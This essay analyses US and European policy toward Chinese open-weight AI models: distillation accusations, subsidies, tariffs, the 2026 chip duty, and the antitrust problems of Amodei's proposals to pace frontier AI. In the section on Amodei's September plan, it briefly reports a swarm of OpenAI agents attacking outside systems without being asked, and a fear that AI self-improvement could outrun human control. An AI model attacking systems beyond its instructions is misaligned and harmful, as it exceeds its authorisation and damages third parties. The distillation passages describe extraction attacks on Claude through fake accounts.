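The US government did not impose a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Zhou described a combination of procurement bans, technical defences by American companies and support for American open models. In September, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency also issued a joint advisory on Chinese AI developers that month.

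In November the administration considered requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, according to CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

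The House committees published the results of their investigation on November 20. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their main recommendations included keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also wanted systematic evaluations and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. Under these measures, a company such as DoorDash could still use a Chinese model for ordinary business.

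The committees compared the spread of Chinese models with that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it without the developer's help, and the developer cannot change that copy from China. But the committees are right that a renamed model is harder to trace than a mast radio and can take months to replace. They also warn that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the successor to a cheap model may cost more.

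The committees consulted frontier developers, which gave the closed laboratories a chance to influence the investigation. But it began in April, before Kimi K3 appeared, and its recommendations did not simply follow those companies' interests. The chairmen asked the administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. These measures would create more competition for OpenAI and Anthropic, and would help Nvidia and Meta, which already had American open models on the market, as well as startups that wanted a cheap alternative to Chinese models.

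A disclosure rule would cost startups less than a ban, but its effect would depend on which models companies had to disclose. If they had to list every model they used, with its developer and the location of the servers, customers could compare the risks. If they had to name only Chinese models, a company running Qwen safely on an American server would have to give customers the same warning as one sending their data to China. Customers would learn less under the second rule, and American developers would get more protection from competition.

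## Claims of unfair trade: distillation, subsidies and tariffs

Model bans and disclosure rules treat Chinese AI mainly as a security risk, but American companies and officials also call it unfair competition. They complain that Chinese developers copy American models, receive subsidies from the Chinese state, and sell below cost. Each complaint could be true without the others, so each needs its own proof.

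| Complaint | What would prove it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Records that a developer collected a rival's outputs by deceit, and a test showing that its model is much worse without them | Detailed records from the accusers, but no such test |
| Subsidy | Government money or discounts aimed at AI companies and large enough to lower their prices noticeably | Local vouchers and cheap electricity, apparently too small to explain the price gap |
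| Selling below cost | Prices below the cost of answering one more query, and a way to recover the losses later | Little, and DeepSeek's own figures suggest the opposite |

### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the modern form of distillation in 2015. A large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce those probabilities. The student learns more from these probabilities than from correct answers alone, because they also show which wrong answers were nearly right.

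Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces. A competitor therefore writes many questions, collects the closed model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest. The competitor can also have its own model attempt a task many times, use the closed model to grade each attempt, and reinforce the high-scoring attempts through training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as an examiner in this way. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material for a reasoning model. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors who use fake accounts and break its terms.

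### What the companies and agencies detected

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it matched some of the account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it detected MiniMax while the company was still collecting exchanges, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

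OpenAI's public accusation contains fewer numbers. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China that month, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees used other companies' routing services to hide their origin. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood also names xAI as an accuser.

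On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency supported the companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models, and lists the models each firm allegedly copied. Z.ai allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

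A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies replied to requests for comment. In July, China's commerce ministry had said that similar accusations lacked a factual basis and applied double standards, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

American developers trained their own models on books, articles and pictures without asking, and many of the authors and artists are now suing them. This is a better example of a double standard than the one defenders of the Chinese companies sometimes give, that American firms learn from Chinese models too. Anysphere, for example, built a product on a Moonshot model, but Moonshot had published that model for others to use, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation.

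The accusers have a commercial interest, and most of their account records are private. Still, the accusations are specific, and several competing companies made them independently. The ministry disputed how much Chinese companies rely on distillation but did not answer the details. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place.

### How much distillation explains

It is much less clear how much distillation contributes to the quality of Chinese models. The advisory calls it "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and says that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. According to Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. In November Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered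 it the main reason, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Washington overestimates the effect of distillation. Distillation helped Chinese laboratories start training models to reason, but DeepSeek's advance with R1 came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Moonshot also developed its own method for making many agents work together. Fedasiuk concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

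The commerce ministry pointed out that leading Chinese and American models often come out close together. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and then switched it off for more than two weeks, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to it before releasing Kimi K3 in mid-July. Three weeks is too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but it may be long enough to improve one that is nearly finished, and MiniMax took only a day to switch to a new Claude model. Moonshot could also have learned from older American models for months.

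The volume of data can also seem either negligible or significant, depending on when in training it was used. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot collected 6.8 billion tokens. It trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the exchanges would have added less than 0.05% to that total. But developers use small amounts of very good data late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples at this stage for R1, so even 150,000 exchanges with Claude could matter.

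Anthropic also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it. This argument is doubtful for the simplest kind of distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses, and Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion weights at a time. One pass over 6.8 billion tokens would therefore take about 1.3 × 10^21 operations. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 900 hours, and forty such chips could finish in a day. The argument is more plausible for reinforcement learning, in which the student model must attempt each task many times.

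A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the American outputs and one without. Only the Chinese developers could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could watch whether Chinese progress slows as American companies get better at blocking distillation, but the November rule on rented chips could also slow it, so the cause would be hard to identify.

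Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities gained through distillation might not last as American companies improved their defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Terms that bar competing models

Closed-model companies forbid distillation by contract. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using its services to build competing products or train competing models, and Google has a similar rule. These terms apply to American startups as well as Chinese companies.

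Contract terms that forbid using a model's answers to train a competitor are an obstacle for domestic newcomers. A new American laboratory that wants to teach its model to write software can pay programmers for examples, which is slow and expensive. Buying answers from Claude would be much cheaper, but Anthropic's terms forbid it. The leading companies, meanwhile, distil their own large models freely. They also enforce the terms against each other. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking them, while OpenAI said it had only been running comparisons that are standard in the industry.

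Open-weight developers usually allow more. Meta at first forbade companies to use Llama's outputs to improve other large models, but dropped that restriction in July 2024. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers allow almost any use. A Chinese model may therefore be the best model an American newcomer can lawfully distill from, and a ban on Chinese models would remove that option as well as a competitor.

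The terms themselves are not regulatory capture, because a private contract is not regulation. They also have a sensible purpose, since fewer companies would pay to develop new models if competitors could copy each one immediately for a tiny fraction of its cost. Patents exist for a similar reason, although a patent expires and its owner has to publish the invention.

Capture becomes possible when companies ask the government to enforce the restriction. In its July statement on open models, Anthropic asked for action to stop "industrial-scale distillation" but did not specify a law. Fedasiuk proposes sanctions for large-scale fraud, such as networks of fake accounts, but not for distillation itself. A rule against fraud would hardly affect an American startup that bought access under its own name. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would protect two or three frontier laboratories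 and disadvantage every other developer.

Some defences against distillation could hurt newcomers even without a new law. The agencies' advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Companies identify suspects by looking for large volumes of repetitive prompts, which a startup may also send when it tests its product thoroughly. The startup could then receive worse answers for months without knowing why. If the government wants companies to alter answers in secret, it should also give customers a way to find out and appeal.

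### Subsidies

Anyone filing a subsidy complaint has to show that a government gave AI companies money or discounts that it did not offer businesses in general, and that this aid lowered the AI companies' prices. Luong's report describes vouchers for users of AI models and provincial offers to halve some electricity bills. These clearly help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

If a chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the chip uses 14 cents of electricity an hour. Halving the bill would save 7 cents, or 3.5% of a rental price of perhaps $2 an hour. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, so the saving could be several times larger, but even that would not explain why Kimi K2.5 cost 75% less than GPT-5.2 in January 2026.

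Supporters of the Chinese companies attribute the low prices to efficiency. An article published by BCCCI credits cheap energy, strong supply chains and a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each token. American developers use that design too, so it can explain only some of the price difference. The article also describes cheap energy for computing as a national priority in Beijing's plans for 2026, which makes it hard to distinguish an efficient energy system from a subsidy.

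State investment may have helped Chinese AI developers more than the electricity discounts did. Z.ai, for example, raised money from funds backed by several Chinese cities. An investment counts as a subsidy if a private investor would have refused the same terms. Investigators would need the companies' accounts and the terms of each deal to establish that. No American agency has published a study of Chinese AI developers that does this.

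American AI companies also seek public money. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and suppliers of electrical equipment. It presented the request partly as a response to China. The request weakens any claim that American developers compete without state help, though Chinese subsidies may still be harmful.

### Prices below cost

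Prices can be below cost in two senses. They may not cover the cost of answering one more query, so the company loses money on every customer. This is a warning sign of predatory pricing, in which a company accepts losses to drive out its rivals and raises prices later. Or prices may cover that cost but not the cost of research and training, which is normal among young technology companies. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them so heavily.

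Chinese developers have published little about their costs. In March 2025, however, DeepSeek estimated that one day of running its models had cost $87,072 in rented chips and would have brought in $562,027 if every user had paid its full prices. Actual revenue was much lower because many users paid nothing, and the cost estimate leaves out research and staff. If the estimate is roughly right, though, DeepSeek's listed prices were well above the cost of answering another query.

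A better test is to look at American hosts, which run Chinese weights on servers in the United States and pay ordinary American prices for chips and electricity. If such a host can profit while charging about as much as Moonshot does, Moonshot does not need to lose money on each query to offer its price. But the host pays nothing towards training the model, so this test cannot show whether Moonshot will ever recover the cost of training.

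The title of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. If so, today's low prices would rise once customers depended on the models. This would be harder with open weights than with most products, because customers can keep running an old model if the new one is expensive. It could work if old models went out of date quickly and every good replacement came with a costly licence.

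American customers are benefiting from the competition. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) describes Chinese models as competitive on capability and much cheaper. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. The 80% cut suggests that OpenAI's old price was far above the cost of answering a query, unless the company is now selling at a loss.

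The damage to American developers still looks limited. Fortune (2026) cites spending data from the payments company Ramp showing that in July, 6.1% of businesses that bought AI paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Those platforms also offer American open models, and the figure excludes companies that run downloaded weights themselves.

### Who has asked for tariffs

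No frontier developer appears to have publicly asked for a tariff on AI models. Neither OpenAI's March 2025 proposals nor the measures Anthropic asked for in July 2026 included one.

Officials have not proposed a tariff on models either, at least in public. In July 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office was looking closely at how China spreads its AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and compared the models to counterfeit goods. OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* quotes both men and notes that restricting open weights would raise problems that earlier protectionist measures did not. Reuters reported that in November the administration was discussing disclosure instead.

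Those asking for tariffs are mostly manufacturers of physical goods. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a lobby group for domestic producers, supported tariffs on imported chips. Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reports that in the autumn of 2026 the trade representative's office kept older tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods after American businesses asked it to. Such requests are easy to trace because, by law, these tariffs end after four years unless someone who benefits from them asks for an extension.

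Critics who accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of seeking tariffs are therefore confusing them with companies in other industries, or confusing tariffs with bans. A tariff would also be a poor way to protect a closed-model company.

### The chip tariff of January 2026

The United States has one tariff aimed at AI. On January 14, 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which covers imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), cites a finding by the Commerce Secretary that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about a tenth of those it needs.

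The duty is much narrower than that reasoning suggests. It applies to chips in either of two groups:

- total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second;
- total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second.

Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names Nvidia's H200, which fits the first group, and AMD's MI325X, which fits the second. Neither the older H100 nor the B200 is covered, because the H100's bandwidth is too low and the B200 is too powerful.

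Most American buyers are exempt. The duty does not apply to chips for:

- US data centres, which the proclamation defines as sites with more than 100 megawatts of new power demand for AI;
- repairs, research and development in the United States;
- startups, which it defines by reference to a securities law that covers companies with revenue below about $1.2 billion;
- consumer products and industrial uses outside data centres;
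- the public sector;
- any other use that the Commerce Secretary thinks will strengthen the American supply chain.

After these exemptions, the duty falls mainly on chips that enter the country and leave again. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they export the goods, but the proclamation doesn't allow this. The timing helps to explain why, since the duty came one day after the government eased its licensing policy for chips such as the H200 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Trump had already announced that the government would take 25% of H200 sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax the chips as imports if they pass through the United States on their way from a factory in Taiwan.

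The duty on an H200 worth $30,000 is $7,500, which Nvidia can absorb or pass on to Chinese buyers. Passing it on would raise costs for American developers' Chinese rivals, but Anthropic had asked the government to block these sales rather than tax them. Higher H200 prices may also benefit Huawei by making its chips cheaper by comparison.

The proclamation does not say who asked for the duty or its exemptions, and attributes the plan to the Commerce Secretary's recommendation. Companies lobbied during the investigation, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, which asked the government to exempt firms already building factories in America. The data-centre exemption suits Microsoft, Amazon and the frontier developers, and its 100-megawatt minimum favours them over a medium-sized cloud company that is too big to count as a startup. That company could still try to qualify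 under the research exemption or ask the Commerce Secretary for relief. There is no public evidence that a large company wanted the minimum in order to gain this advantage.

The plan's second phase would put broader tariffs on chips and offer discounts to companies that invest in American production. These tariffs would affect far more buyers, so the record of who requests which exemption will matter more.

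### Whether a tariff could reach a model

AI models arrive over the internet, so customs officers can't inspect them as they would a shipment of chips. Since 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization have agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The agreement is temporary, and members have had to renew it repeatedly. The 2024 extension ran until March 31, 2026, at the latest. Some members have argued that the agreement covers only the transmission, not its content. The United States has long wanted to make it permanent and has pressed trading partners to support this. An American duty on downloads would contradict that policy and invite other countries to tax American software.

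American trade law has a similar difficulty with intangible things. Section 232 allows the president to adjust imports of an "article". In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the same word in another trade law means a material thing, in a case about digital models of teeth that a company had sent from Pakistan to Texas. That decision does not bind a court interpreting Section 232, but a company fighting a tariff on model weights would cite it.

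Anti-dumping law also covers only goods. It allows extra duties when a foreign company sells merchandise in the United States for less than its fair value and this materially injures an American industry. To determine fair value, the Commerce Department usually starts with the price in the seller's home market. For Chinese products, it often estimates what the labour, materials and energy used would have cost in another country. These methods are awkward to apply to an AI model, because nearly all the cost comes before the first sale and the developer may give the model away. Duties against subsidies are also limited to merchandise.

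Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is a better fit because it lets the trade representative respond to unreasonable foreign practices with fees or restrictions on services as well as duties on goods. The office used it in 2025 to charge fees on Chinese ships in American ports, but suspended them within weeks as part of a truce. In theory, the office could investigate distillation or subsidies and charge a fee on Chinese AI services. So far, its large cases concern other issues. USTR (2026) announced in November that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce.

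The trade representative could also punish distillation with tariffs on unrelated Chinese goods. American importers of furniture or machinery would pay these first, while Moonshot would pay nothing. Beijing might prefer such tariffs to sanctions. In July 2026 it protested only mildly against new American tariffs but threatened "all necessary measures" against sanctions on its AI companies, according to Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions* (2026).

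Emergency powers have become less useful for tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which Trump had based his broadest tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. Trump then imposed a 10% tariff under Section 122, which allows temporary duties for balance-of-payments problems, but the US trade court declared that unlawful too, according to JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026). The emergency law still lets a president block transactions with a foreign company, so a president may be able to ban foreign products even though he can't use the law to put tariffs on them. That power doesn't cover "informational materials", and no court has decided whether model weights qualify.

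### A 100% duty on a service and on a free download

Suppose the government found a legal way to charge a 100% duty on Chinese models, and a startup processed 50 billion tokens a month at January 2026 prices. Suppose also that an American host charged $1.40 per million tokens to run the same weights Moonshot offered at $1.20.

| Option | Monthly price before duty | Duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
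| Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| The same weights on an American host | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| GPT-5.2 from OpenAI | about $240,000 | $0 | about $240,000 |

The weights are free to download, so a 100% duty on them would be zero. The startup would therefore move to the American host and pay $10,000 more a month. Moonshot would lose a customer to the host, but the government would collect no money and OpenAI would gain nothing. Even a startup that stayed with Moonshot would still pay half of OpenAI's price. The duty on the service would have to reach about 300% to make the two prices equal.

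Officials could assign the weights a value, perhaps based on what Moonshot spent on training. But the weights only have to enter the country once, and after that American companies can copy them from each other. A tax on every use would avoid this problem, but it would fall on American hosts and their customers, and someone would have to check which models they ran.

A duty could be more effective against Chinese models with private weights than against those with published weights. It could therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish weights, which a closed-model company would not want.

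### Electric cars and infant industries

Supporters of restrictions often compare Chinese models with Chinese electric cars. The United States raised its tariff on those cars to 100% in 2024, which kept out nearly all of them. The tariff worked because every car has to cross the border and costs thousands of dollars to build, whereas a model can be downloaded and copied for almost nothing. The comparison is more useful for security policy. The United States wrote a separate rule against Chinese software and hardware in connected cars to address the risk that they might spy on drivers or be controlled remotely. Security risks need rules of this kind because a tariff raises a product's price without making it safer.

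The European Union's response to Chinese electric cars is closer to what a serious subsidy case would require. The European Commission investigated for more than a year, asked manufacturers for their accounts, and set extra duties of 7.8% to 35.3% depending on how much help each had received. It started the case without a formal complaint from the car industry, and German carmakers, who sell many cars in China, opposed the duties. A similar AI case would have to set separate rates for Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and would probably find large differences between them.

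An older defence of tariffs is the infant-industry argument, that a new industry may have high costs at first and need protection while it learns. John Stuart Mill accepted this only if the industry could eventually survive without protection, and the economist Charles Bastable added that the industry's later benefits had to exceed the cost of protecting it. The argument does not fit OpenAI and Anthropic, which already lead the world in AI.

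The infant-industry argument fits American open-weight developers such as Reflection AI better. A tariff would still be a clumsy way to help them, because it would raise costs for startups that use Chinese models. Shared computing power or government contracts would help without raising those costs, but taxpayers would pay for them, and officials might choose the wrong companies.

China's chip industry may be the clearest example of an infant industry in this dispute. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of the Chinese market, much as a very high tariff would, which gives Huawei customers while it improves its chips. If Huawei becomes competitive as a result, it will have passed Mill's test for protecting an infant industry.

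### When the foreign rivals are American

In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google are the foreign companies, and local firms ask for protection from them. In March 2025, about 100 European companies and organisations, including the aircraft maker Airbus and the French cloud company OVHcloud, signed an open letter to the European Commission. They asked for formal requirements that public bodies "Buy European" technology, and for a public fund to invest in it. That October, the Commission's AI strategy encouraged a buy-European approach in the public sector, with an emphasis on open-source models.

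The signatories clearly stand to gain, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market. In their letter, they ask for preference over foreign competitors more openly than any American frontier developer has in public. Whether this amounts to capture depends, as in Washington, on whether policy changed because of it and whether the public is worse off. Their demand for European suppliers is not unusual, as the United States has had a Buy American law for federal purchases since 1933.

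The European case grew stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models worldwide after an order from the US government, and European customers lost access. No one can switch off downloaded weights from abroad, so on this risk Europe has a better argument against closed American models than Washington has against open Chinese ones. The argument supports having a reserve supplier for hospitals and ministries, but not a rule for every public purchase, which would make agencies pay more even where a short interruption would do no harm.

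European suppliers also disagree about what should count as European. OVHcloud could run Alibaba's Qwen on servers in France, and no American order could stop it. A rule based only on the location and ownership of the servers would count this service as European, and European cloud companies would profit. Mistral, the French AI developer, would do better under a rule that also required the model to be European. Officials who write the definition will be choosing between these businesses as well as between Europe and America.

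## Agreements among leading developers to slow down

Developers can agree among themselves to slow down without the government action that tariffs, chip controls and testing laws require. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the leading developers coordinate how fast they improve their models. Unlike a request to restrict a rival, his plan would slow Anthropic too. But it resembles a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit what they offer so that none has to compete as hard.

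### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, so courts will not consider any justification for them. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, which nearly always hurt customers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says that a joint pause in AI development might also be illegal per se, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

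Agreements to limit quality can also break the law. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike the car makers, who held back a safety improvement, AI developers would hold back capabilities to gain time for safety, but their customers would still get a worse product than under competition.

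Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. An American engineers' association banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, since the likely victims of an AI catastrophe are not their customers. But a company that relied on such leniency would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

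Asking the government to impose the same restraint is legal. In the 1950s a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign against truckers, partly to persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the Sherman Act did not apply, even if the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors, because people have a right to petition their government. In 1965, in a case about large coal producers and the miners' union, it confirmed that this protection covers lobbying of executive officials. The rule, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after the two cases, does not protect a "sham", such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a rival. Most lobbying for a barrier to entry is therefore lawful, however harmful the result, so critics of regulatory capture have to oppose it through politics.

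An industry safety standard falls between a private agreement among competitors and a petition to government. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards, which often help customers. But in 1988 the Supreme Court considered a vote at a private fire-safety association whose electrical code many states copied into law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost 394 to 390. The steel companies argued that they had in effect been lobbying the states. The court held that the petition rule did not protect them, because they had a commercial interest in the product and had set the standard themselves. AI developers who wrote a standard to exclude open-weight models would run a similar risk.

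| What the developers do | Position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several ask Congress to make everyone slow down | Protected, even if they hope to hurt rivals |
| All obey a law that makes them slow down | Lawful |
| They write a common safety standard | Usually depends on its effects |
| Each hires the same auditor, which can tell them to pause | Uncertain |
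| They agree with one another to delay new models | Probably illegal, whatever the reason |

Felstead discusses the shared auditor in connection with a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, if a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Separate contracts with one auditor would be easier to defend than a joint promise, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A pause needs verification and penalties for defectors to hold, but in court both would be good evidence of an illegal agreement.

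### Amodei's plan of September 2026

Some of the companies' employees had already called for a slower pace. In July, "Pacing the Frontier," a statement circulated among staff at frontier laboratories, collected more than 1,100 signatures, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and might outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

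His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, where compliance would be hard to verify.

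Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei wanted an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, but did not propose to stop training models. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would provide the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

Agreements among leading developers to slow down invite suspicion, although they have an innocent explanation. A cautious company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a careless one, and coordination removes this risk. Felstead points out that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked all laboratories to pause for six months, received tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. None could be confident that the others would follow. But members of a price-fixing ring also want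 to be sure that nobody will undercut them. Whether the public should object depends on how much safety it would get in return for slower progress.

### The cartel objection

The argument against an agreed pace is that if no company may improve faster than the others, the companies stay in their current order, and each can spend less on competing without falling behind. If the limit also applies to companies that never agreed to it, newcomers cannot catch up. The leaders would then get most of the benefits of a cartel at the expense of customers and newcomers, even if nobody became any safer.

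Whether an agreement to slow down would keep the leader ahead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a follower needs six months to reach the leader's current level. If both companies had to work at half speed, the follower would need a year. If companies instead had to stop at a certain level of capability, and only the leader had reached it, the follower would catch up in six months and the leader would lose its advantage. A leader that wanted to protect its position should prefer an equal speed limit to a capability threshold.

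Slowing down could save developers a lot of money. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so spending a tenth less would save it about $1 billion a quarter. It could also use the spare chips to serve more customers, and its existing models would take longer to go out of date. But a company that charges high prices for the best available model loses some of that income if its next model comes late.

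An agreement to slow down would work as a cartel only if customers had no other suppliers. If the leading American developers slowed down while Chinese open-weight models kept improving, customers could switch to those models, and the agreement's members would lose revenue. Amodei combined his plan with support for tighter chip controls, which would restrain Anthropic's Chinese rivals while the agreement restrained its American ones. Like the chip controls alone, this combination fits a security motive as well as a commercial one.

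Cartels also tend to break down because their members cheat. In 1964 George Stigler argued that collusion works best when competitors can easily detect secret price cuts. Evaluators inside each company would make cheating on an agreed pace much easier to detect. A safety agreement needs such monitoring, which would also make this agreement more durable than an ordinary cartel.

### Five principles for a law

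On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved the emphasis from an agreement to legislation. He proposed five principles, whose details come partly from the long quotations in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
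2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives them roughly the access an employee has.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** The government holds back models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

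As in Anthropic's June proposal, the government could block a dangerous release. It could now also block training and internal use.

A law would solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Unlike a private agreement, it would also bind companies that never agreed to it, which makes the objection about newcomers more serious.

The speed limit would be easier on a newcomer than a long review before release, because the developer could sell its new model during the wait. The limit's effect on competition would depend on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". If officials compared each new model with the best one in the world, mostly the leader would have to wait. If they compared it with the same company's previous model, a follower might have to wait at every step while catching up, and the leader would keep more of its advantage.

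Some of Amodei's other requests are hard to reconcile with a search for protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they comply with AI laws. Every large developer, including Anthropic, would then face more legal risk.

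### What Anthropic gave up

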